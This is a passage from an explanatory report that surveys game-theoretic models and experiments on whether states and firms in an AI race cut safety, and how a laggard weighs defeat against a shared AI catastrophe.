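States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety to get ahead if they find they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (m). With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44 and a cost of defeat of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that secrecy is more dangerous than openness when m is below 6 and less dangerous when m is above 6. At m = 6, a state in an even race could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 95 percent by halving its safety, if its rival did not respond.

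Secrecy about capabilities is dangerous mainly because it leads weak states to cut safety. A state that knows only its own capability can still tell whether it is probably behind, and the weaker it is, the less safety it chooses. If each state knows the other's capability, one that is far behind can see that cutting safety would gain it little. Risk is higher still if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because a state's own caution then protects it less from the other's carelessness.

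In the missile race of the 1950s, secrecy led the United States to believe it was behind and to act accordingly. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, most countries without nuclear weapons can see how far behind they are, and they accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing.

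Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it. Also, the danger in the missile race came from a larger stock of weapons, whereas in the model it comes from deploying an unsafe technology.

### When the laggard gives up

So far we have assumed that the laggard stays in the race, but racing is expensive, and a state that is far behind may decide that it isn't worth the cost. Economists call this the discouragement effect. A laggard 4 units behind with σ = 1 has a 0.003 percent chance of winning. Doubling σ multiplies that chance by more than 700, but only to 2.3 percent. If staying in the race costs more than 2.3 percent of the prize, the laggard is better off quitting.

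When one side is discouraged and reduces its effort, the leader can reduce its effort too. Ryvkin (*To Fight or to Give Up?*, 2022) studied contests with a fixed deadline in which each player can see the other's position. Effort was high while the players were level and collapsed soon after one took the lead. A larger prize therefore did not always increase their total effort.

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) models a race in which the player who is behind can gamble or give up. Both players pay a running cost to stay in, and each can make steady progress or take a risky move. A breakthrough arrives at a random time, and whoever is ahead at that moment takes the whole prize. While it stays in, the laggard always takes the risky move, however poor the average return, because if it played safe the leader could do the same and the gap would never close. It drops out once the gap reaches a certain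 size. If the gamble gets worse, the laggard quits sooner rather than playing safe.

In this model, the leader prefers the safe move, with one exception. When the laggard is close to quitting, the leader will take a risky move that is slightly faster on average, even if the extra speed alone would not justify the risk. It does so because a little more progress could force the laggard out, and because it is so far ahead by then that it would probably still win after a bad result.

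The size of the prize did not affect the choice of spread in the first calculation, but it helps determine when the laggard quits. If the risky move is as fast on average as the safe one, Liu's equations imply that raising the leader's expected winnings from 10 to 100 times its running cost doubles the gap at which the laggard drops out. As the prize grows without limit, so does that gap. A state that expects the winner to take everything would therefore keep gambling from much further behind than a firm pursuing an ordinary patent, because the cost of research would seem small compared with the prize.

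That conclusion leaves out disasters, which can cause losses far greater than the cost of the research itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyzes when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safer. It found that a laggard that is not very capable, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderately hostile, uses the risky technology only if it catches up.

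## How bad defeat must look before a state risks a shared disaster

A state that is behind and skips safety work to move faster may win the race, but it may also lose control of its AI and ruin every country, including itself. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much worse that disaster would be than defeat.

Suppose a win scores 0 for the laggard, a safe victory by its rival scores −e and a shared disaster scores −1, where e is the cost of defeat. Suppose also that the leader is careful, so only the laggard can cause a disaster. If the laggard is careful too, it wins with probability p and otherwise loses, which is worth

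−(1 − p) × e

If it cuts corners, its chance of a safe win rises by Δp and it causes a disaster with probability d. It loses in the remaining cases, so cutting corners is worth

−(1 − p − Δp − d) × e − d

Subtracting the first value from the second leaves Δp × e − d × (1 − e). As long as e is below 1, the laggard therefore gains by cutting corners when

d < Δp × e/(1 − e)

When the laggard cuts corners, it makes defeat less likely and both victory and disaster more likely. Each unit of probability that shifts from defeat to victory raises its expected payoff by e, and each unit that shifts from defeat to disaster lowers it by 1 − e. The laggard will therefore accept up to e/(1 − e) points of added disaster risk for each point added to its chance of winning.

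| Cost of defeat (e) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points of disaster risk accepted per point of winning | 0.11 | 0.43 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 9 |
| Highest acceptable disaster risk when Δp = 0.10 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 10% | 15% | 40% | 90% |

The limit rises steeply at the right of the table because 1 − e, the extra harm of a disaster, approaches zero. At e = 0.9, a state that would otherwise certainly lose would accept a 90 percent chance of disaster for a 10 percent chance of victory. That is an extraordinary preference if the disaster would kill most of its people.

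The laggard's original chance of winning, p, drops out of the inequality. Being behind still matters, because it affects how much haste can raise a state's chance of winning. A leader that already wins 97.7 percent of the time can add at most 2.3 percentage points. If it causes a disaster, it usually loses a victory it would otherwise have had, while a laggard would usually have been defeated anyway.

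Δp counts only safe wins, which are easy to confuse with finishing first. Suppose haste raises the laggard's chance of finishing first from 10 to 25 percent, but a hurried system that finishes first causes a disaster 40 percent of the time. Safe wins rise only to 15 percent, so Δp is 5 points and d is 10 percent. At e = 0.6 the limit on d is 7.5 percent, so the laggard should hold back. A government that counted every first-place finish as a safe win would put Δp at 15 points and the limit at 22.5 percent, and would go ahead.

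### The cost of defeat as a floor

The extra harm of a disaster compared with defeat, 1 − e, can deter the laggard from gambling, as a fine could have deterred the failing firm's owners. As e approaches 1, that extra harm shrinks to zero, so the laggard has little more to lose from a disaster than from defeat, much as limited liability caps the owners' losses.

At e = 0.5, the laggard values defeat halfway between victory and disaster, so it is indifferent between certain defeat and an even chance of victory or disaster. Its payoff across the three outcomes is convex when e is above 0.5 and concave when e is below 0.5.

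The floor depends on how the government values defeat. Suppose defeat would do 30 percent as much harm as a disaster, measured in lives and wealth, but the government treats it as 80 percent as bad. The government can add ten percentage points to its chance of winning by accepting a 20 percent risk of disaster. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1, the government gains 0.10 × 0.8 − 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 on average by its own valuation. In lives and wealth, the country loses 0.11, so the gamble is bad on average, as the firm's project was. The government may have misjudged what defeat would bring, or it may value independence more than lives and wealth.

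Believing that the winner takes everything does not by itself put e close to 1. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, score a safe win 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a disaster −C, so W = 1 means that the loser gets nothing. Converted to the scale used here, their scores give

e = W/(1 + C)

If the winner takes everything and a disaster is no worse than getting nothing (C = 0), e is 1. It falls to 0.5 if a disaster is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), and to 0.2 if a disaster is four times as bad (C = 4). A government that believes second place is worthless can therefore still have good reason to be careful, because extinction is worse than getting nothing.

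In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either races or pauses to make its technology safe. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, its technology causes a disaster 15 percent of the time. A laggard in a winner-take-all race might win 12 percent of the time if both states paused. In that case, at the lowest level of uncertainty about the outcome that Roussel and colleagues consider, their formulas imply that racing against a paused leader would raise the laggard's chance of a safe win to 32 percent and create a 5.7 percent risk of disaster. The laggard gains from this if e is above 0.22, or equivalently if C is below about 3.6. The leader prefers to pause even against a racing laggard if C is above about 1.4. When C is between these values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome they call Subversion.

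### Preferring disaster to defeat

If e is above 1, the inequality sets no limit. The laggard would rather see a disaster than lose, so it would accept a risk of disaster even if doing so did not improve its chance of winning.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, find this attitude in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. But officials could accept such a risk without thinking defeat is worse than disaster. To raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points, a state would accept a risk of just under 10 percent at e = 0.5. To raise it by thirty points, the state would accept that risk at e = 0.25.

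They contrast this with the three-in-a-million limit that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set for the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A state that applied the same limit to a ten-point gain would have an e of about 0.00003. Losing a major war would be terrible, so such a small e makes sense only if the disaster is almost unimaginably worse. A government's e therefore depends on which disaster it has in mind. A government that pictures a severe accident will have a higher e than one that pictures human extinction, even if both think defeat would be equally bad.

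Polls suggest that some people put e above 1. Time magazine reported that when a Gallup poll during a crisis over Berlin asked Britons whether they would rather be Red than dead, 31 percent chose Red, 21 percent chose nuclear war, and 48 percent refused to answer. Only 3 percent of Britons thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war, so few of those who chose war can have expected to survive it. In a 1961 poll, 82 percent of Americans preferred nuclear war to communism, according to the online exhibit *Better Dead Than Red*. But respondents didn't have to act on their answers, and people who thought their country could survive a nuclear war might choose it even with e below 1.

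An AI disaster might leave no survivors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore calls it unrealistic to treat defeat and disaster as equally bad, since states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. It also points out that a lower e can sometimes encourage racing, because a state that breaks an agreement in order to race might lose, and defeat is less bad when e is low.

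### When waiting makes the technology safer

In the discussion so far, the laggard could only proceed carefully or rush. It may also be able to wait until it understands the technology better. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model this choice in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

In their model, two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's. In every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. The most capable version it can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster, because the state has had little time to learn how to handle it. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of failure or disaster.

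The payoffs are again 0, −e and −1, with e between 0 and 1. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. If both states deploy at once, the one with the more capable version gets the first chance to win.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, where the only version it can build is a risky one. Let h be the chance that an attempt fails harmlessly and d the chance that it causes a disaster. If waiting would mean certain defeat, the laggard should deploy when

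e × (1 − h) > d

This is the earlier inequality in another form, with Δp equal to 1 − h − d. The table applies it to three laggards that face the same 20 percent risk of disaster.

| Laggard | Safe win | Disaster | Harmless failure | Deploys if e is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.33 |
| Middling | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.50 |
| Weak | 5% | 20% | 75% | 0.80 |

A state that is behind in the race cuts corners on safety if it is capable and its rival is hostile. If it is weak, or could tolerate its rival's victory, it waits until it catches up before doing so.

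A laggard that catches up to level 2 can build the same version with a lower risk of disaster, say 2 percent instead of 20. If both states then wait for full mastery, each has an even chance of winning, so waiting is worth −e/2. Deploying the safer version early is better only if e × (1 − h) is more than twice that version's risk (0.04 in this example).

For the capable laggard in the table, this gives three ranges of e. When e is below about 0.07, neither state deploys anything until it has mastered the technology, so there is no risk. When e is between 0.07 and roughly a third, the laggard waits while it is behind, but both states deploy the safer version once they are level, so a tie is riskier than a gap. When e is higher, the laggard deploys the version with the 20 percent risk while it is behind, so a gap is riskier than a tie.

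Stafford and colleagues prove that this pattern holds when the safer version is safe enough, the riskier one is neither too safe nor too dangerous, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. Where the model allows several stable outcomes, they compare the least dangerous ones, but real rivals may end up in a worse one. The leader may also take more risk when it faces a desperate laggard, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

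Safety research can backfire for a related reason. Suppose Δp is 0.10 and e is 0.6, so the laggard will accept at most a 15 percent risk of disaster. If cutting corners carries a 20 percent risk, the laggard holds back and adds no risk. If researchers then reduce the risk to 10 percent, the laggard goes ahead and adds a 10 percent risk. Reducing it to 1 percent would leave much less danger, but still more than when the laggard held back.

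An agreement might remove the laggard's reason to gamble. *The IAEA Solution*, a companion paper, studies agreements in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the further behind a laggard is, the worse a disaster must be to stop it from racing against a paused leader. In the winner-take-all example, the disaster's severity, C, has to reach about 1.6 for a state level with the leader, 3.6 for a laggard with a 12 percent chance of winning and 4.2 for one with almost no chance.

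The two models differ in when a disaster can happen. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's technology can cause one, so a laggard that almost never wins almost never causes a disaster. It also gives up nothing by racing. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a weak laggard that deploys and gets its turn runs the full risk of disaster, however small its chance of success. This second model fits AI better if a dangerous system could escape human control before it gave anyone a decisive advantage.

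### Whether haste raises the chance of winning

All of these calculations assume that cutting corners on safety makes victory more likely, and the size of that gain is also assumed rather than measured. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, state that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, citing an unpublished paper. Roussel and colleagues treat safety as a tax on capability, and Emery-Xu and colleagues subtract it from performance.

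The assumption is plausible for tests and staged releases, which take time. It is less plausible for work that makes an AI system follow instructions, because a state can hardly dominate a rival with a system that ignores its orders. A state that skipped that work might have a system sooner without winning any sooner.

The leader may respond by abandoning caution as well. In Roussel and colleagues' example, the laggard then goes back to finishing first only 12 percent of the time, and the risk of disaster rises to 15 percent whoever wins. Once the leader is equally unsafe, the laggard's restraint no longer prevents a disaster, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that greater danger can then lead states to race under a wider range of conditions. The leader might instead attack the laggard's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to expect disabling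 sabotage if they make a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

Any such response matters a lot because the acceptable risk shrinks in proportion to Δp. At e = 0.8, a laggard can accept a 40 percent risk of disaster if it gains ten percentage points from haste, but only a 4 percent risk if it gains one.

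In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is more dangerous than its advocates believe, and that the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. The first point raises d in the inequality, and the second lowers e. Diffusion would also lower e, by letting the loser share in the gains.

### Whether the laggard judges the risk correctly

A laggard also needs an estimate of d, and experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Roussel and colleagues chose their 15 percent figure after comparing several surveys. Typical forecasts put the chance of human extinction at around 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of researchers in a large survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. With Δp at 0.10 and e at 0.6, a government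 would gamble if it adopted the 5 percent figure but not if it adopted the 31 percent figure.

The surveys asked about the dangers of AI in general, but d is the extra risk that comes from hurrying, so neither figure is quite what the laggard needs. If a careful project would carry a 10 percent risk and a hurried one 15 percent, d is only the difference, 5 percentage points.

Misjudging the rival can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival's capability may put too much effort into performance and too little into safety. Rendall and colleagues expect such errors to be common in AI, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and existing tests are imprecise and often wrong.

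Rendall and colleagues also warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose that hurrying adds a 20 percent risk of disaster and that a laggard should accept at most 15 percent. The laggard's estimate of the risk follows a bell curve centered on the true value, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A single laggard then has a 16 percent chance of underestimating the risk enough to hurry. If there are five laggards and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one hurries is 58 percent.

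Governments may also be more likely to underestimate the risks of AI than to overestimate them. A government that cannot bear the thought of defeat has a motive to believe the experts who say that haste is safe. If it disregarded the risks, as Japan's staff officers disregarded their country's weakness before 1941, it might gamble even though it would have chosen to wait, given its own values and an honest estimate.

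## Why models disagree on whether a worse catastrophe restrains the race

In the calculations so far, a state that fears a worse disaster takes less risk, because defeat looks milder by comparison. Several models of an AI race give the same result. In another, the size of the disaster does not affect whether a state deploys its AI before a rival does. The models differ mainly in whether a state makes a disaster less likely by holding back.

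### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, and the team with the best performance (its capability minus its safety, s) always wins. The rest works as in the later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with payoffs of 1 for a safe win, 1 − e for a rival's safe win and 0 for a disaster.

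Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ, and finishing first is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(n × e)

If that number is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

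Now suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team stops competing once the leader's safety falls to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level.

A worse disaster makes both kinds of race safer because it lowers e. In a winner-take-all race, as before, e is 1/(1 + C), where C is the disaster's severity. For two teams with μ = 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks:

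| Severity of disaster (C) | Cost of defeat (e) | Risk if nobody knows any capabilities | Risk if everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0% | 42% |

Adding teams can undo the benefit. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, the risk at C = 3 is 60 percent instead of zero.

### How the catastrophe cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan looks at the end of a race, when two states must each decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Suppose that winning costs 0, defeat costs e and a disaster costs 1. The rival is about to deploy a system with a disaster risk of d, and the state could get in first with a system that is equally risky. Going first is worth

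−d

and being beaten is worth

−d − (1 − d) × e

The state faces the same risk of disaster, d, whether it goes first or is beaten, so that term cancels. The two outcomes differ by (1 − d) × e, the chance that the rival's system works multiplied by the cost of defeat. Going first is therefore better whenever e is positive and d is below 1. With d = 0.5 and e = 0.3, going first is worth −0.5 and being beaten is worth −0.65.

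Tan puts the argument in terms of money. AGI is worth V, deploying it costs I, it works safely with probability π, and a disaster costs each state D. The state that comes second gets a share S of the value. The two payoffs are

Going first: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Being beaten: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

Suppose V is 30, I is 10, π is 0.8 and S is zero.

| Cost of disaster (D) | Going first | Being beaten | Advantage of going first |
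|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 14 |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 14 |

Making the disaster ten times as damaging does not change the advantage of going first. With these numbers, a state would rather go first than be beaten if V is above 12.5, whether D is 100 or 1,000. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above 37.5 when D is 100, or above 262.5 when D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and this higher threshold the "suicide region". States in this region deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so, and the region grows as the disaster gets worse.

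The assumption that the follower gets almost nothing matters less here than it may seem to, because D cancels out whatever the follower's share, S, is. The share determines how much a state wants to be first. If S rises from zero to 0.25, for example because the gains from AI spread, the lower threshold doubles to 25. If the two states share the value equally, neither has any reason to go first.

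Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that does not strike first can expect to avoid the war. Its payoff from waiting is about zero, and D appears only in the payoff from striking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. For the same reason, a large enough penalty that fell only on the state that deployed a failed system would deter it. In the example, a penalty above 70 would be enough, even though a shared loss of 1,000 is not. But it is hard to see who could impose such a penalty on a great power.

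The cancellation compares going first with being beaten and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. In the example with D at 100, a state that goes first expects to lose 6, but it would lose nothing if neither state deployed. A state in the suicide region would therefore prefer to hold back if it could be sure its rival would too. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way, but accepts that a leader would put safety first if reliable monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time.

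Waiting also matters in the model because safety improves with research time. If the states learn at a rate of 0.5 a year, the risk of disaster is 37 percent after two years and 14 percent after four. But a state that waits the extra two years gets the lower risk only if its rival waits as well.

Tan and an article for the Lowy Institute both place the current race between the United States and China inside the suicide region. Nobody has measured V, D or π, so this placement is an illustration.

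### How a worse catastrophe can make restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines an earlier decision, in which two countries simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI carefully or to accelerate. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Both countries lose c if either accelerates.

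With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, a country's expected payoffs are as follows:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 60 | 44 − c |
| Country accelerates | 76 − c | 60 − c |

Against a careful rival, accelerating pays only if c is below 16. More generally, two careful countries have no reason to change course if

c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

Below that threshold the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. Above it they are in a coordination game, in which each does better by matching the other, so the stable outcomes are that both accelerate or both are careful. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging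 each other, and finds that adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

The right-hand column of the table shows Tan's result. If the rival accelerates, the country bears the loss c whatever it does, so c cancels out and accelerating is better by 16. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a worse catastrophe restrains a country only if it expects its rival to be careful, which is consistent with Tan's result.

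A country does not have to be certain that its rival will be careful for holding back to be the better choice. If the rival is careful with probability q, holding back is better when q × c is above 16. The country must therefore be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will be careful at c = 20, more than 40 percent sure at c = 40, and more than 10 percent sure at c = 160. A worse catastrophe lowers how sure the country needs to be, but it has no effect on a country that is certain its rival will race.

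Restraint can also be stable in the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which each state either pauses or races at a 15 percent risk of disaster. Their model includes the capability gap between the states (Δ) and uncertainty about the technology (σ), as well as the winner's advantage (W) and the severity of a disaster (C).

They divide the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. In Trust, two outcomes are stable: both states race, or both pause. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Their formulas give the following ranges of C at the lowest level of uncertainty they consider, for a level race and for the laggard described earlier, which has a 12 percent chance of winning.

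| Race | World | C if W = 1 | C if W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Preemption | below 1.6 | below 0.8 |
| Level | Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.8 to 5.9 |
| Level | Safe Harmony | above 8.9 | above 5.9 |
| One state behind | Preemption | below 1.4 | below 0.7 |
| One state behind | Subversion | 1.4 to 3.6 | 0.7 to 2.2 |
| One state behind | Safe Harmony | above 3.6 | above 2.2 |

When the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, less severe disasters are enough to make the states pause. At C = 3, for example, a laggard that believes the winner takes everything races while the leader pauses, but a laggard that expects to keep 30 percent of the value of winning if it loses also pauses. Subversion, in which only the laggard races, can still occur with the smaller advantage. At C = 1, both states race when the advantage is 1, but only the laggard races when it is 0.7.

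More uncertainty also favours restraint, because racing adds less to a state's chance of winning. If σ doubles and W stays at 1, Trust in a level race begins at a C of 0.8 and Safe Harmony at 2.2.

### What restraint does to the total risk

In a level race with W = 1 and the lower uncertainty, a state that races against a paused rival wins 82 percent of the time, which raises the total risk of disaster from zero to 12.3 percent. If the rival is already racing, the total risk is 15 percent if the state also races and 12.3 percent if it pauses, because the paused state still wins 18 percent of the time with a safe system. Pausing therefore removes 12.3 percentage points of risk in the first case and only 2.7 in the second. This is why the disaster has to be much worse for a state to pause whatever its rival does (a C of 8.9) than for it to pause when its rival also pauses (a C of 1.6).

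In Tan's model, restraint removes no risk, because the rival deploys anyway and a state that goes second never wins. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, restraint removes all the extra risk if the rival is careful and none if the rival accelerates. They point out that the game would change if a second accelerating country made a catastrophe more likely. In the example above, if the second country added more than 16 to the expected loss, a country would be careful even against an accelerating rival.

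A state also need not face the same risk whoever deploys. Suppose that a rival is about to deploy a system with a disaster risk of r, and that the state can get in first with a risk of d. Going first is better when

d < r + (1 − r) × e

With a perfectly safe rival, r is zero and the state accepts any risk below e, which is the earlier inequality for a laggard that would otherwise certainly lose. With an equally risky rival, d equals r and the state always goes first, as Tan finds. Between these cases, the highest risk the state will accept depends on both r and e:

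| Risk of the rival's system (r) | e = 0.8 | e = 0.4 | e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| 10% | 82% | 46% | 19% |
| 30% | 86% | 58% | 37% |

As the disaster gets worse, e approaches zero and the limit falls towards r. A very severe catastrophe can therefore stop a state from adding to the risk that its rival already creates, but not from taking a risk of the same size.

If a state believes its own system is safer than its rival's, a worse disaster makes it more eager to go first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". If the state puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, the premium is 10 when a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and 100 when the loss would be 1,000. A worse disaster has the opposite effect on a laggard that knows its hurried system is less safe than the leader's. If the percentages are reversed, the laggard's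 incentive to go first falls by 10 or 100.

Roussel and colleagues, like Abraham and colleagues, assume that somebody will win even if both states are careful. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* assumes instead that if both hold back, nobody builds superintelligence. A state then compares the present situation with building alone. At a 10 percent risk of disaster, building alone is worthwhile only if the disaster is less than nine times as bad as winning is good. The severity of defeat does not affect this comparison, because a rival that is not building cannot win. In this model, fear of defeat cannot break a pause that both states trust, but it can lead a state to abandon a pause if it doubts its rival.

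### Racing when the prize is not worth the risk

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. A state races because it believes that the first superintelligence will overpower every other military, and because it cares most about its own survival. But a rival that believes the same has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that could defeat any army would also be the worst to lose control of. A lasting lead would require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. The few people who commanded such a system could also overthrow their own government.

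On the first danger, Katzke and Futerman add that a rival might refrain from attacking if it thought it could still win the race, but it would think so only if the race were dangerously close. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because rivals can keep up if their spies can steal the leader's work and have more reason to use force if they can't. A state that is behind might therefore attack instead of gambling on its own technology.

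They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which each prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained. They argue that because mutual restraint is so much better for states than a mutual race, states could rely on inspections that were far from perfect. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, a larger c likewise reduces the confidence a country needs.

The argument shows that both states would be better off if neither raced, but not that a state should hold back while its rival races. One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples gives a state reason to race. In the example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome equally bad whether or not China controls the system. A government that considers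 only national survival would then build, because building carries the smaller risk.

An agreement would reverse that choice if it brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent. The choice could also reverse if the government judged Chinese dominance to be less bad than a loss of control. Suppose it counts a loss of control as 1 and Chinese dominance as 0.3, and thinks China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. Its expected loss from holding back is then 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.074, less than the 0.1 from building.

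*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number, all the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris account (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

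One firm's caution also reduces the total risk by less when more firms are competing. Suppose that every firm's system carries a 20 percent risk and all are equally likely to win. If one firm made its system perfectly safe without slowing down, the total risk would fall to 10 percent in a race between two firms, but only to 18 percent in a race among ten. This effect should be weaker between two states than among many firms, unless each state has several competing developers.

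In the same model, if a firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Restraint then lowers the total risk by slowing competitors, an effect the cancellation leaves out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that if one state races, its opponents are more likely to race as well.

### Early and late in a race

The models in which a worse catastrophe restrains states fit the early part of a race best. When AGI is still years away, a rival has time to see a state's restraint and respond to it, and both have time to make their systems safer. Abraham and colleagues also study a race that runs in rounds, with ordinary returns from AI in every round until AGI arrives. In that race, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Suppose c is 10 in the earlier example, so that in a single decision each country would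 gain 6 by accelerating alone. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, being careful is stable as long as it brings at least 0.67 more per round in ordinary returns than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, being careful has to bring at least 6 more per round.

The cancellation applies in the last moments of a close race, when a state is convinced that its rival will deploy a dangerous system and can deploy one that is no more dangerous first. It also requires the first deployment to prevent the second. If both states deployed systems with independent 20 percent risks of catastrophe, the total risk would be 36 percent, and either state could reduce it to 20 percent by holding back. Belief in a winner-take-all race supports the assumption that only one system gets deployed, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could stop its rival's project. If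 the first system brought only a modest lead, the rival could still deploy its own, so holding back would again reduce the total risk.

A laggard is less likely than a level rival to meet these conditions. To go first, it usually has to deploy a system less tested than the leader's, which adds risk. If the leader is careful, the prospect of a severe enough catastrophe should deter the laggard. The danger is greatest when the laggard thinks the leader is about to deploy something almost as unsafe as its own system. Tan warns that monitoring, which calms a race while both sides are far from AGI, could set off a "breakout" near the end, because the laggard would learn that it was about to lose and might launch an unsafe system in self-defence.

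The two kinds of model also differ on what would follow a limited AI disaster that raised everyone's estimate of the danger. Roussel and colleagues would expect more room for a pause. They point to growing public concern since 2023 and to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Tan would expect little change unless the disaster led to penalties or a sharing of the prize, and notes that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. Neither observation settles the matter, because states can declare their concern without holding back, and the United States and China may have sped up because the prize looked larger, even if the danger did weigh on them.

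## What experiments show about players who fall behind

In the models so far, states work out what serves them best. Experiments can test whether people who fall behind take more risks, and whether a winner-take-all prize is the reason.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Players also earned a few points in every round:

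| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe moves created a risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. The risk rose in proportion to the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a player who made unsafe moves in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

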